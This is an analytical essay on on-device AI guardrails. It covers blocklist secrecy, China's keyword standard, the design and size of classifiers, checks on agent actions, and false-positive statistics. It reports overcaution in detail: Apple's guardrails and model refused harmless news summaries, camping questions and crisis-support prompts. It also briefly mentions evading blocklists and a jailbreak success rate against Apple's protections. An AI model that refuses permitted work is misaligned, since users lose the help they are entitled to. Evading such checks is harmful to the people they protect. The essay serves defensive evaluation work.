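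Publishing the lists had a limited effect on Apple's security because it did not disable them on anyone's phone or reveal the guardrail classifiers. The developer who published the files described the lists as an additional step that runs before a safety model, and said that what the model catches was much harder to extract. A harmful request that avoids every listed term may therefore still fail at a later layer, so the lists alone don't show what Apple's features permit.

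### Should blocklists be secret?

The main argument for secrecy is that a published blocklist is easier to evade. Someone who wants to get a slur past the filter can check which spellings the list omits instead of guessing. A new entry on an overrides list is especially sensitive because it may reveal a weakness in the model that the vendor hasn't fixed. A company might also reasonably prefer not to distribute a list of racial slurs in a dozen languages.

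Keeping a blocklist secret protects it only partly, because people can infer its rules by testing what it blocks. Citizen Lab recovered more than a thousand of Apple's engraving rules without seeing the list. Someone trying to get a single word past a filter needs far fewer attempts, and on their own phone they can usually make as many as they like. Secrecy probably slows down casual users. It also stops people from collecting every gap at once and sharing them, which may be its most useful effect.

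The main argument for publishing blocklists is that outsiders can find mistakes and abuses that the company has missed or would rather not discuss. In 2025, casual readers found the misspelled name and the translated Danish list within a few days. Citizen Lab's work may have achieved more, since Apple dropped its political filtering in Taiwan within months of the first study. The timing doesn't prove that the study caused this, and the same publicity did not end the filtering in Hong Kong. But without the study, most people in Taiwan would have had no way of knowing the rules existed.

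Political censorship strengthens the case for openness, because software that blocks slurs can also block dissent if given a different list. Citizen Lab's *Apple Engraving Censorship Explained* makes this point about the engraving filter, which mostly blocked vulgar and racist terms in Canada and the United States but also suppressed political speech in China. It raises the same concern about Apple's plan at the time to scan photos on people's devices for child sexual abuse material. A vendor can update a list quickly, and if the list is secret, users may never learn that its purpose has changed.

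Outsiders can test a secret list by trying terms, as Citizen Lab did, but this can show only that a term is on the list. Only somebody who can read the complete list can establish that a whole category, such as domestic politics, is absent. Instead of publishing the list, a vendor could give independent reviewers access under an agreement not to publish the entries. Citizen Lab asked that Apple be able to explain why it blocks each term, which is simpler and arguably more demanding. Judging by the fan forum and the ten Zhangs, Apple would have struggled to do this in 2021.

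It also makes sense to keep only some entries secret. Secrecy may protect people for a few weeks while the vendor fixes a newly discovered way of provoking hateful output. But hiding a prime minister's name protects hardly anybody, since anyone who tries the name can see that it is blocked, and it conceals a decision about political speech from the people it affects. A vendor would lose very little security by publishing its rules on politics, religion and personal names and sharing the rest only with reviewers.

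### What China requires of keyword lists

Some countries require companies to keep a blocklist. China's national standard for generative AI services, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), took effect on November 1, 2025, and has a section on models that run on users' devices. That section requires providers to include a security module on the device that uses "technologies such as keyword libraries" to review what the model generates, and to update the keywords regularly when the device is connected to a network.

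The module must also keep safety logs, and either upload them when the device is online or let someone export them. This is hard to reconcile with the privacy that local models are supposed to offer. The standard doesn't specify what the logs must contain. Recording only which rules matched would reveal less than keeping the whole conversation, but even a list of the political keywords matched on someone's phone could reveal a lot about them.

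For services in general, providers must also check what users type, using keywords, classifiers or other means. If a user repeatedly enters prohibited material, the provider must take measures such as suspending the service, and it must announce this rule in advance. This partly solves the problem of unlimited attempts, but it requires the provider to keep count of what each person has tried to write.

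According to an appendix, the keyword library should contain at least 10,000 keywords, and the provider should update it at least once a week. The library should cover 17 kinds of risk. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", including promoting terrorism, promoting pornography, subverting state power and harming the national image. These eight need at least 200 keywords each. The other nine are forms of discrimination, such as by sex, age or ethnicity, and need at least 100 each.

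These minimums add up to only 2,500 keywords, so a provider has to find another 7,500. The standard lets the provider choose them, which fits Citizen Lab's observation that China has no central list and that each company develops its own. Because the target is numerical, a company that is a few thousand terms short has an incentive to copy them from an older list, including outdated entries such as defunct websites and forgotten disputes. The standard doesn't require providers to publish their keywords, so outsiders would have difficulty finding out whether a company had done this.

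It is uncertain how strictly the authorities apply all this. The appendix is for reference, and the "GB/T" in the standard's number marks the standard as recommended, not mandatory. But companies have a strong reason to follow it, because it is meant to support the registration and testing of AI services. CSET, the Georgetown University research center that published the English translation, considers it unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are.

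The standard also tries to limit mistaken refusals. Providers must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or that obviously invite illegal content, and they must answer all others. To test this, the appendix recommends at least 500 questions that a model should not refuse, with at least 20 on each of a range of subjects, including China's political system, its history, ethnicity and religious belief. A separate set of at least 500 questions tests whether the model refuses what it should. A provider that relied on keywords alone would struggle to do well on both sets, because the two will share much of their vocabulary.

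## Choosing a classifier small enough for the device

A guardrail classifier can use context to distinguish meanings that a blocklist can't. In *LiteLMGuard*, Nakka, Dani and colleagues (2025) first tried keyword rules for screening prompts on Android phones, and dropped them because the rules didn't handle varied wording. But a classifier needs memory and processing time on a device that already has to run a generative model, so much of the design work goes into making the classifier small.

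### From a taxonomy to a score

The developer starts with a taxonomy, a list of harms with a definition of each. Apple's 2025 taxonomy has 6 categories and 58 subcategories, and covers areas such as slurs and hate symbols, controversial topics, and stereotypes. Apple updates it as its models gain abilities and testers find new problems. Learn Prompting's *Apple's Ethical AI* describes another version with 12 categories and 51 subcategories. Apple's *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* doesn't give the size or design of the guardrail models, or say whether they score each subcategory separately.

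Developers then train the classifier on labelled examples of harmful and harmless text. According to *Lightweight Safety Guardrails Using Fine-tuned BERT Embeddings* (2024), Meta trained its first Llama Guard, a widely copied classifier, on 14,000 conversations, each labelled as safe or as one of six risks. Nakka and colleagues used only 2,440 prompts. For each of 61 harms, they had OpenAI's GPT-4o write 20 prompts it could answer and 20 it could not. This method is quick, but the labels reflect what GPT-4o would refuse, which may differ from what the app maker wants to block.

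Developers can draw on human judgment without having people label all the training data. For *LIONGUARD 2*, a classifier for Singapore's government, Tan, Chua and colleagues (2025) compared six people's labels with those of six language models. They then used the three models that best matched the people to label all their data, including 26,207 training texts.

Training usually begins with a model already trained on general text. A program runs each example through the model, compares the score with the label, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Training a small classifier is fast. Nakka and colleagues needed at most 30 minutes on one workstation graphics card.

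The classifier turns a text into a long list of numbers, and its last layers, called heads, turn those numbers into a score between 0 and 1 for each harm. The app then compares each score with a threshold. For harms that come in degrees, Tan and colleagues use two scores: p₁, the probability that the text reaches at least the milder level, and p₂, the probability that it reaches the severe one. Since any text that reaches the severe level also reaches the milder one, p₂ is never greater than p₁. For example, a comment with scores of 0.9 and 0.2 is very probably discriminatory (the milder level) but probably not hate speech (the severe level). Their classifier also has a separate safe-or-unsafe score, which conflicted with the category scores in about 4% of examples, so developers have to choose which one to use.

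Category scores let an app do more than refuse. In the Apple forum thread *Improved Guardrails Error Handling*, a developer described an app for people trying to use less social media. The app asks the model whether a user seems to be in deep distress so that it can show crisis resources, but the guardrails often block the response. The developer asked Apple for more specific errors. An error that identified self-harm as the reason would be enough for the app to show those resources.

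### How much memory the classifier needs

The memory for a model's weights, in bytes, is the number of parameters multiplied by the bits per parameter and divided by 8.

| Model | Parameters | Bits per parameter | Memory for weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's 2025 on-device model | 3 billion | 2 | 0.75 GB |
| Small generative classifier | 1 billion | 4 | 0.5 GB |
| The same classifier, compressed further | 1 billion | 2 | 0.25 GB |
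| Mid-sized encoder | 395 million | 8 | 0.4 GB |
| Very small encoder | 15 million | 32 | 0.06 GB |

A 1-billion-parameter classifier has a third of the parameters of Apple's model but needs two thirds of the memory. Keeping both loaded takes 1.25 GB. A phone could load the classifier only when needed, but then the user would have to wait for it.

The size of the weights is only a starting point for estimating memory use, because a running model also needs room for its intermediate results. In *MobileGrail*, Zhang, Li and Chen (2026) ran a 2-billion-parameter classifier on a phone chip at 4 bits. Its weights should take about 1 GB, but the program's memory use peaked at 3.67 GiB (3.9 GB). At 8 bits the peak was only slightly higher, at 3.79 GiB. Another of their classifiers, with 1.6 billion parameters, used 1.10 GiB and was typically not much slower. Developers should measure memory use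 on the phone before choosing a model.

Compressing the classifier to 2 bits as well could make it less accurate, because its weights would be rounded so heavily. Apple simulated the rounding during training so that the weights could adjust to it, and added adapters to recover lost quality. Even so, its on-device model's score fell from 67.8 to 64.4 on a test of general knowledge, and from 85.1 to 82.3 on a test of following instructions. These results don't directly predict how much accuracy a classifier would lose, but they suggest it would lose some.

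In *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4*, Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues (2024) shrank one of Meta's classifiers from 2.8 GB to 440 MB. They removed 4 of its 16 layers and narrowed the rest, which left 1.1 billion parameters, and then stored most of the weights in 4 bits each. The model could output any of about 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), but its verdicts used only 20, such as "safe", "unsafe" and the category numbers. They therefore deleted the output weights for the other tokens, which saved 131 MB. Finally, they trained the small classifier to match the scores of one with 8 billion parameters, a technique called distillation.

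In English, the compressed classifier wrongly blocked 8.4% of harmless examples, slightly fewer than the 9.0% before compression. But wrong blocks rose in six of the eight other languages tested and stayed level in two. In French they rose from 1.2% to 7.2%, and in German from 6.0% to 13.5%. These results don't support the paper's introduction, according to which the compressed version improved on wrong blocks and overall accuracy in five of the eight. A vendor that tests its compressed classifier only in English could easily miss such an increase.

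### Encoder, generative classifier or adapter

An encoder processes the whole text in a single pass, interpreting each word using the words on both sides of it, and outputs all its scores together. A generative classifier, such as Llama Guard, is a small language model that generates its verdict one token at a time. According to *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026), current classifiers like Llama Guard have 1 to 9 billion parameters and take seconds to run on an ordinary processor. Even the compressed Llama Guard took up to 2.5 seconds to produce its first token on a Motorola phone, a noticeable delay before every answer.

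The clear advantage of the generative design is that developers can write the taxonomy into the classifier's prompt and change it later without retraining. Encoders have begun to offer some of this flexibility. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes an encoder that takes its label definitions as part of the input, so developers can choose which of its supported checks to run. In one pass it can label the prompt and the response and detect 14 kinds of harm and 11 jailbreak strategies. Its accuracy is competitive with that of generative classifiers 23 to 90 times larger.

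*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) compared generative classifiers that differed only in whether they were trained to reason in writing before giving a verdict, and found that reasoning did not improve accuracy. A 395-million-parameter encoder trained on the same data did well with about a hundredth of the computation. Na cautions that existing tests may be too easy to show a benefit from reasoning. This seems fair, since reasoning ought to help most with difficult requests, which are rare in collections of obviously harmful prompts.

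Nakka and colleagues put a far smaller classifier on phones, an encoder with 15 million parameters. It checks only prompts and averages about 135 milliseconds across three Android phones. They built it because compression can weaken a generative model's safety tuning as well as its general ability. Of the seven small models they tested, three failed to refuse more than 80% of plainly harmful requests. Adding the classifier cut unsafe responses by an average of at least 87%.

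They measured their headline figure of 94% filtering accuracy on two collections that contain only harmful prompts, so a filter that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Their own test set gives better evidence on wrong blocks. On that set, the classifier stopped 2.92% of harmless prompts, which fits 7 errors in 240 prompts, too few for a precise estimate. GPT-4o wrote those prompts too, and people's real messages are messier.

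A third design adds the classifier to the main model. LoRA-Guard, which Elesedy and colleagues introduced in 2024, is an adapter that reuses what the main model has already computed about the text. *Defensive M2S* (2026) reports that this reduces the extra parameters by a factor of 100 to 1,000, which makes the design attractive for phones with little memory. *PGuard* (2026) takes a similar approach on servers, using the main model's internal states to score each token as it is generated.

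Such a classifier also works only with the model it was made for, and that model has to start processing a prompt before the classifier can judge it, as *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) points out. Apple's adapters each work with a single version of its on-device model, so a classifier built as an adapter would need retraining for every new version. The design therefore suits a vendor that controls both the model and its updates. A separate encoder is the better starting point for an app maker who wants to check ordinary text.

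### Checking prompts, replies and partial text

An input check can save computation by stopping a request before the main model processes it. In *SAFESHIELD*, Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary (2026) arranged existing detectors around a 4-billion-parameter model and tried 400 harmful requests with different checks removed. With both the input and output checks in place, 1 request succeeded. Removing the output check left that number unchanged, removing the input check raised it to 27, and removing both raised it to 66. Removing the input check also raised the average time per request from 0.3 to 4 seconds, because many more requests reached the later stages.

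The output check looks useless in that experiment only because all the requests were openly harmful. It matters more when an ordinary question produces a bad answer. An app maker who can run only one check should choose based on whether the app is more likely to get openly harmful requests or to give bad answers to ordinary questions.

In a second experiment, Zhou and colleagues tested the safety layer on 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts. The model alone blocked 69% of the harmful prompts and allowed 98.5% of the harmless ones. With the safety layer, it blocked 88% of the harmful prompts and allowed 89.5% of the harmless ones, so the layer stopped 38 more harmful prompts but also 18 more harmless ones. Many app developers would find that trade-off hard to accept, because harmless requests normally far outnumber harmful ones.

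They report no test on a phone. One of their output checks detects invented facts by generating several more replies to the same question and comparing them. A server can generate these replies in parallel, but on a phone the check could make the user wait several times as long and use more of the battery.

An output check also has to fit the way apps display text. Waiting for the whole reply gives the classifier the most context, but the user either sees nothing until the check finishes or may read harmful text before then. Several research groups have therefore trained classifiers to judge partial replies. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) describes one trained on 29,000 exchanges with individually labelled tokens. Alibaba's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes two versions of a classifier, one that judges the finished reply and another that labels each new token as safe,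 unsafe or potentially controversial.

A classifier that judges every token may block a harmless sentence before it is complete. For example, "The easiest way to hurt yourself" may continue "is to lift with your back". *SentGuard* (2026) attributes unstable verdicts and frequent wrong blocks to such fragments. Its classifier checks each completed sentence while the main model writes the next one, and the app displays only sentences that have passed. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) instead trains a classifier to predict whether the rest of a reply will be harmful. This allows earlier intervention but risks blocking replies that would have been harmless.

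Checking by sentence is probably the best compromise for a phone. Suppose a reply has 200 tokens in 10 sentences and each check takes 135 milliseconds. Checking after every sentence takes 1.35 seconds, most of which passes while the model is still writing. Checking after every token would take 27 seconds with the same classifier. A classifier designed for streaming would be faster because it can reuse its earlier work instead of starting again at each check.

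Checking images requires either a separate image classifier or one that accepts both images and text. Apple's 2025 on-device model can read a flyer in a photo, but a text-only classifier cannot check the flyer's words unless other software extracts them first. The part of Apple's model that processes images has 300 million parameters. Giving the classifier its own image-processing part of that size would add 0.15 GB at 4 bits per parameter. Testing is also harder, because few public safety tests combine images with text or cover many languages, as François and colleagues found.

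### Languages the training data leaves out

Presumably, the multilingual adapter in Apple's guardrail models lets the classifier apply what it has learned in one language to another and handle messages that mix languages, while the language-specific training data supplies slang and insults that a translation would miss.

Singapore is a hard test of this, because people there mix English with Chinese, Malay and Tamil, often in one sentence. Tan and colleagues trained the same kind of classifier on different data and compared the results by F1, a score out of 100 that falls with both wrong blocks and misses. The average F1 was 45.3 with public English collections alone, 80.3 with comments from Singaporean forums alone, and barely a point higher with both combined. They also had a language model translate the local comments into Malay and Tamil, but adding these made the classifier worse, they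 suspect because the translations lost some of the toxicity. This is a good reason to doubt any safety data made by translation, as readers doubted Apple's Danish blocklist.

LionGuard 2 scored 88.1 on a test of Singlish, Singapore's mixed English, against 55.2 for an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard. Its trained classifier would fit easily on a phone, with 0.85 million parameters taking up 3.2 MB. But the classifier works on embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and these come from a closed model that runs on OpenAI's servers. Every message would have to leave the phone, which defeats much of the purpose of a local check.

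A developer could substitute an embedding model that runs locally, but the Singlish score dropped to between 44.6 and 61.4 with the three open models that Tan and colleagues tried. So none of these local setups had both the small size and the high score. Tan and colleagues consider the choice of embeddings decisive and recommend that developers repeat the comparison on their own data.

The speed figures are also inconsistent. Tan and colleagues give 250 tokens per second for the embedding step, 15,000 for the classifier and about 300 for the whole system. Run in sequence, the two steps would process only about 246 tokens per second. Reusing saved embeddings could explain a higher figure, but Tan and colleagues describe that as a further improvement. Either way, the embedding step, which runs elsewhere, takes almost all the time.

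### Judging an agent's actions

Some on-device models act as agents that operate apps as well as write text, so checking their text is not enough. A tap on "Confirm" can be harmless or harmful depending on what the user asked for. Zhang and colleagues built MobileGrail, a classifier that checks each action before the agent carries it out. It uses the screen, the proposed action and the user's request to judge whether the agent should go ahead.

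MobileGrail's main idea is to separate two labels that earlier systems combined. "Unsafe" applies only to the action that does the damage, while "block" can apply earlier. Suppose someone asks an agent to send money to a friend whose number is in a chat message. The agent finds the number at step 2 but selects a different recipient at step 6, and would complete the payment at step 9. MobileGrail may block from step 6, the first action that doesn't follow from the request, and must block by step 9.

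With only one label, a developer who marks step 9 alone teaches the classifier to wait until the last moment. Marking early steps, such as opening the payment app, teaches it that those steps are dangerous in themselves, so it will obstruct ordinary payments. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, OS-Sentinel, an earlier system that flags signs of risk, blocked 57.1% of harmless tasks.

The payment example also shows how a short context can leave out information the classifier needs. A model's context is the material it can take into account at once, and a longer one needs more memory and time. MobileGrail receives at most the three previous steps, so by step 6 it no longer has the screen with the friend's number. Zhang and colleagues make up for this by having the classifier keep a running record of what the user authorized, what untrusted text on the screen asked for, and what the agent has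 already done. When they removed the record from one version, it stopped 72.8% of violations instead of 82.8% and blocked 35.7% of harmless tasks instead of 20.5%. Text classifiers have the same weakness when a harmful request is spread over a long conversation.

MobileGrail was trained on 23 apps and tested on 9 others. Most of the 32 apps were mock-ups, and their records showed exactly which action caused harm. The best 2-billion-parameter version stopped 76.2% of violations, compared with 64.5% for the same model before training, and it intervened too early in 5.2% of cases, down from 58.6%. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the much larger Google model that supplied MobileGrail's training examples, stopped 95.5%, but using it means sending every screen to a server.

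Zhang and colleagues also report a typical delay of 4.7 seconds on a phone chip, about the same as for Gemini over the network. That figure is for a different version, compressed to 4 bits and trained to reason more briefly, which stopped 71.4% of violations and blocked one harmless task in seven. The delay applies to every action, so the nine-step payment would take about 42 seconds longer.

In a live test with a 27-billion-parameter agent, the uncompressed classifier reduced fully successful attacks from 13 to 3 in 110 tasks. Partly successful attacks rose from 12 to 18 because an attack interrupted midway counts as partial. The agent also completed 58 tasks instead of 48. When MobileGrail blocks an action, it explains which limit the action would cross, and the agent can return to what the user wanted.

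## Measuring wrong blocks and missed harm

Developers who publish a guardrail classifier usually report how much harmful text it stops and how much harmless text it blocks. An app maker also needs to know what share of blocked requests are actually harmful. That share depends on how common harmful requests are, and in most apps they are rare.

### Why most blocks can be mistakes

The miss rate is the share of harmful requests that a filter lets through. The wrong-block rate is the share of harmless requests that it stops. Precision is the share of blocked requests that are harmful. The same three measures apply to responses.

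Suppose an app receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 0.1% are harmful. Its filter catches 90% of those and wrongly blocks 2% of the rest.

| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmless requests | 19,980 | 979,020 | 999,000 |
| All requests | 20,880 | 979,120 | 1,000,000 |

A filter that misses 10% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 2% of harmless ones can still be wrong in most of its blocks when harmful requests are rare. If 1,000 out of a million requests are harmful, the filter blocks 20,880 requests but only 900 of those blocks are correct, a precision of 4.3%. It blocks about 22 harmless requests for every harmful one.

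Precision is this low because harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1, so even a 2% wrong-block rate produces far more wrong blocks than correct ones. Catching every harmful request at the same wrong-block rate would raise precision to only 4.8%. Reducing wrong blocks helps far more. If the wrong-block rate were 0.1% and the filter still caught 90% of the harm, it would block 999 harmless requests and its precision would be 47%, meaning slightly more than half of its blocks would still be mistakes.

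This problem doesn't show up in many published tests because they contain about as many harmful prompts as harmless ones. On 500 of each, the original filter would correctly block 450 prompts and wrongly block 10, for a precision of 98%. F1, the score that Tan and colleagues used for LionGuard 2, combines precision with the share of harmful prompts caught, so it also depends on the ratio of harmful to harmless prompts. The filter's F1 would be about 94 on the balanced test and 8 in the app.

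Accuracy, the share of all requests that a filter handles correctly, is an even worse guide. This filter is 98.0% accurate, but having no filter would be 99.9% accurate, since 99.9% of the requests are harmless.

The share of requests that are harmful also differs between apps. If it were 5%, as it might be in an open chatbot, the same filter would have a precision of 70%. A vendor therefore can't give a single precision figure for a guardrail that thousands of apps share. It could instead publish the miss rate and the wrong-block rate, which depend much less on that share, and each app maker could use them to estimate precision for its own app.

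For an individual user, the wrong-block rate matters more than precision. If the rate is 2%, someone who makes 20 harmless requests in a day has a 33% chance (1 − 0.98^20) of at least one wrong block, compared with a 2% chance if the rate is 0.1%. These figures assume that wrong blocks fall evenly on all users, but someone who keeps a diary about an illness will probably get many more than someone who asks for recipes.

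### Moving the threshold

Lowering a classifier's threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones. The table shows this with invented but plausible figures for one classifier, applied to the same million requests at three thresholds.

| Threshold | Miss rate | Wrong-block rate | Harmful requests stopped | Harmless requests stopped | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
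| 0.3 | 3% | 6% | 970 | 59,940 | 1.6% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 2% | 900 | 19,980 | 4.3% |
| 0.9 | 40% | 0.1% | 600 | 999 | 37.5% |

Raising the threshold to 0.9 lowers the wrong-block rate to 0.1%, but the filter then misses 40% of the harm. The developer needs a better classifier to reach 0.1% while catching 90% of the harm.

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 blocks 300 more harmful requests and 18,981 more harmless ones, or about 63 harmless requests for each harmful one. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.3 blocks about 571 more harmless requests for each additional harmful one. Few people would accept 571 wrong blocks to prevent one rude joke, but some might accept them to prevent one reply that encourages self-harm. This is a good reason to give each category of harm its own threshold.

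A request that scores 0.9 can be far less than 90% likely to be harmful. Suppose the developers trained the classifier on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, and 90% of the examples scoring 0.9 were harmful. That score is then nine times as common among harmful requests as among harmless ones. But harmless requests are 999 times as common as harmful ones in the app, so the odds that a request with that score is harmful are 9 to 999, a probability of just under 1%.

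Settings can also have misleading names. In *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models*, Abdulkadir (2025) tested a filter with a "mild" mode that blocked scores of 0.5 and above and a "strict" mode that blocked scores of 0.8 and above. The strict mode was more lenient because it let through scores from 0.5 up to 0.8, which the mild mode blocked.

App makers can't always choose a threshold. Microsoft's *Content Safety Moderation with Windows Copilot Runtime* explains that Windows lets them set the sensitivity for prompts and responses. When a contributor to *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?* asked Apple for something similar, Apple staff offered a single permissive setting for certain tasks, which is a much less precise control.

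### When two layers miss the same things

Adding a second layer can reduce misses without changing either threshold. Suppose an input check misses 10% of harmful exchanges and an output check misses 20%. Together they miss 2% if their errors are independent, and up to 10% if the output check also misses everything the input check missed.

Shared training data pushes the result toward the higher figure, because both classifiers learn from the same omissions and labelling errors. If the examples contain no Finnish insults, both will probably be bad at recognizing them. If the labellers marked a certain kind of threat as harmless, both will learn that mistake. Using two separate datasets doesn't help much if the same language model wrote both, or if both were labelled under the same taxonomy.

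This can happen simply because some requests are hard for both layers. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 harmful exchanges use slang that is missing from the training data. The input check misses 84 of these and 16 of the other 800, which gives its overall miss rate of 10%. The output check misses 80% of the exchanges with slang and 5% of the others, which gives its overall miss rate of 20%. Even if the two checks are independent within each group, both miss about 67 of the exchanges with slang and about 1 of the others. The combined miss rate is 6.8%, more than three times the 2% you get by multiplying the overall rates.

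An app maker can measure how often both layers fail together by running them on the same harmful prompts and counting the ones that both miss. The Swiss-cheese model of safety, in which one layer catches what another misses, is reassuring only if that count is low. A modest keyword list from someone who knows the local slang may add more protection than a second classifier with better test scores, if that classifier was trained on the same data as the first.

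Extra layers also produce extra wrong blocks. If two layers each wrongly block 2% of harmless requests, together they wrongly block between 2% and 4%, depending on how much their mistakes overlap. Independent layers catch more harm but also block more harmless requests, so an app maker who adds a layer may need to raise the blocking thresholds of both layers.

### Wrong blocks on Apple's platform

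Apple's June 2026 announcement of its third-generation models reports how often graders preferred them to the previous ones, but gives no error rates for the guardrails. Much of the public evidence about wrong blocks comes from complaints on Apple's developer forums.

In the thread *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*, a developer who wanted to summarize articles in a newsreader reported that the guardrails in the 2025 test versions of iOS 26 rejected many of them, especially political stories from mainstream outlets such as Politico. Another contributor wrote that they rejected any article about somebody dying. A third was building a camping assistant, a sensible use for an offline model, and reported errors on more than half of prompts, including questions about purifying water and where to put a tent.

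The third test version, in July 2025, seems to have made errors much more frequent. In *"FoundationModels GenerationError error 2" on iOS 26 beta 3*, one developer reported that errors had risen from about 10% of requests to all of them. Others put the figure at roughly half, or at 90% of "normal content". Apple's sample app for planning trips failed every time. The guardrails also blocked a blogger's harmless recommendation of a folding phone stand.

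Country names appeared to be part of the problem. One developer in the same thread asked matching questions about New York and Sweden, such as what the population was and whether the people were friendly. Five of the six questions about New York got through, and all six about Sweden failed. This is better evidence than most of the complaints because the questions in each pair differ only in the place name. It doesn't explain why Sweden set off the guardrails, or why a question about New York's "size" failed when one about its "landmass" got through.

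Another developer got Apple's sample app working by deleting an example itinerary for a trip to Japan. That fits the theory about country names, but the deletion also shortened the prompt, and someone else had noticed errors only on prompts longer than about 4,000 characters. Either or both explanations could be right, and Apple did not settle the question in its replies in the thread.

A year later, the developer of a snooker app reported a similar problem in *False-positive guardrail blocks guided generation for sports data*. A test version of iOS 27 had blocked a request for information about Judd Trump, a professional player. The app's own server supplied the facts, so the model only had to present a verified name, nationality and date of birth. The error message did not identify the cause. The obvious guess is that the guardrails reacted to the surname he shares with the US president,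 as a crude blocklist might. The developer pointed out that they could not rename the player to get around the block.

The most worrying report comes from the developer of one sec, an app for people trying to use less social media. The guardrails often cause its crisis-support feature to fail. The developer writes in *Improved Guardrails Error Handling* that a significant fraction of the app's users have ADHD or struggle with their mental health.

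An average wrong-block rate could easily hide a failure like this. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 conversations involve serious distress, and the guardrails wrongly block 5 of those 10 and none of the others. The wrong-block rate is 0.5%, which many app makers would accept, but the crisis feature fails in half the conversations where someone needs it.

Some errors may have nothing to do with the content. In *Error with guardrailViolation and underlyingErrors*, a developer asked the model to extract the time from a reminder to go to the gym at 7 p.m. The system returned a warning about unsafe content, but the error details showed that it could not find one of its own safety files. Blocking everything when part of the filter is missing is a defensible design, but an app maker who counts such errors as classifier mistakes will look for the fault in the classifier instead of the missing file.

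These are individual reports, and none gives a rate for Apple's guardrails in general. Developers whose apps work have little reason to post, and nobody knows how many harmless requests went through. The reports do establish that certain kinds of wrong block happened, and some include a prompt that others could try. They are far less useful for finding misses, because a blocked request visibly breaks an app, while a harmful reply may reach only one user and never be reported.

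### Apple's replies and the permissive setting

Apple's staff acknowledged the problem in 2025. In *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?* they apologized for "all the headaches" and said they were working to reduce false positives. They also asked developers to send prompts that had failed, which they said help them find blind spots in their own tests. In the thread about the third test version, Ziqiao Chen advised developers to remove potentially sensitive words, add detail to very short prompts, and file a report if the content was harmless. That advice can help with an app's fixed prompts, but a developer can't reword an obituary that a user wants to summarize.

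Apple's main workaround was a permissive setting for transforming content. It is meant to let apps work on existing text even if the subject is unpleasant. For example, a fair summary of a news article about a murder has to mention the murder. Apple staff described the setting as a way to "turn the guardrails off" for this kind of task and warned that it is not appropriate for every use.

The permissive setting applies only when the model returns ordinary text. Apps often use what Apple calls guided generation instead, in which the model fills in a structure that the app's code can read, such as a player's card with fields for name and nationality. The default guardrails still apply to guided generation. The snooker developer found that, with the permissive setting, the model wrote a good paragraph about Judd Trump, but the request for a structured card still failed.

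The other limit is that the model's safety tuning remains in place. In *Model w/ Guardrails Disabled Still Frequently Refuses to Summarize Text*, a developer of a news app reported that the guardrail errors had stopped but the model now often wrote a sentence declining to summarize the article. When told to give reasons, it called a story about a politician's influence over the Federal Reserve board unsafe and another article biased. Apple's engineer cautioned against treating such explanations as accurate error messages, because the model generates them like any other text.

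The engineer explained that an app can reliably detect a refusal by the model only under guided generation, so an app maker has to choose between relaxed guardrails and reliably detectable refusals. The news developer tried many articles both ways, because some worked only with the permissive setting and others only without it. Each article that fails the first time takes extra time and battery power on the phone.

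Apple's other replies mostly asked for more information. It said it was investigating the report from one sec. The news developer, who had filed about a dozen reports since June 2025, complained of seeing no activity on any of them. Apple may still have reviewed them, and it released guardrail improvements in early 2026. But app makers can't plan a product around a fix with no date, so they have to find out for themselves what the current version blocks.

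### Choosing test prompts

Apple's talk on prompt design and safety advises developers to collect prompts that cover all the major uses of an app, along with prompts that may cause safety problems. The most informative prompts are often harmless but sensitive. They should resemble what the app's users write, such as a diary entry about a violent crime against a friend, a question about blood sugar, an obituary, or a message that quotes an insult in order to complain about it. The set should also include names of countries and public figures, and other names that resemble them.

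Pairs of similar prompts are especially useful. If a recipe app accepts "how to kill the heat in a curry" but rejects "how to kill the smell of fish", the developer learns that the word "kill" alone doesn't trigger the block, which a single rejection would not show. The New York and Sweden questions were another such pair, and comparing them took no special equipment.

The app maker also needs a sample of ordinary requests, because a set of deliberately awkward prompts will overstate how often most users are wrongly blocked. Suppose the filter wrongly blocks 10% of the sensitive prompts and 0.1% of the ordinary ones, and 5% of real requests are sensitive. The overall wrong-block rate is then about 0.6%. Both original figures are worth keeping, because the overall rate hides the 10% rate for people who make sensitive requests.

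The harmful prompts should cover every category that the app needs to block, at several levels of severity, because a filter that misses every veiled threat may still have a decent average. The set should also include innocent questions that tend to draw bad answers from the model, since openly harmful requests may never reach the output check. A low miss rate on this set is weak evidence that the filter will stop people who try to evade it. In deliberate attacks on Apple's protections, RSAC researchers reported success with 76 of 100 prompts. They told Apple in October 2025 and said that Apple had hardened the protections in iOS and macOS 26.4.

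Because Apple's guardrails vary by language, each language the app supports needs its own test results. Apple's 2026 announcement lists 25 languages. Translating the English prompts is a reasonable start, but native speakers need to add local slang, local politicians and harmless words that look bad. They should also test mixed-language messages if the app's users write them.

### How many prompts are enough

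Small tests can't detect small error rates. If a filter wrongly blocks none of n randomly chosen harmless prompts, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. China's national standard recommends at least 500 questions that a model should not refuse. A perfect score on 500 would still be compatible with a wrong-block rate of 0.6%, or about 6,000 in a million harmless requests. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 prompts without an error.

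Doing that in 25 languages would take 75,000 prompts. Somebody would have to write them, and running them on one phone at 3 seconds each would take about 62 hours. A small company will probably do better with 3,000 prompts in its main language and 300 in each of the others. With 300 prompts, it can still detect a serious failure, such as a filter that blocks every mention of Sweden, but it can't rule out an error rate just under 1%.

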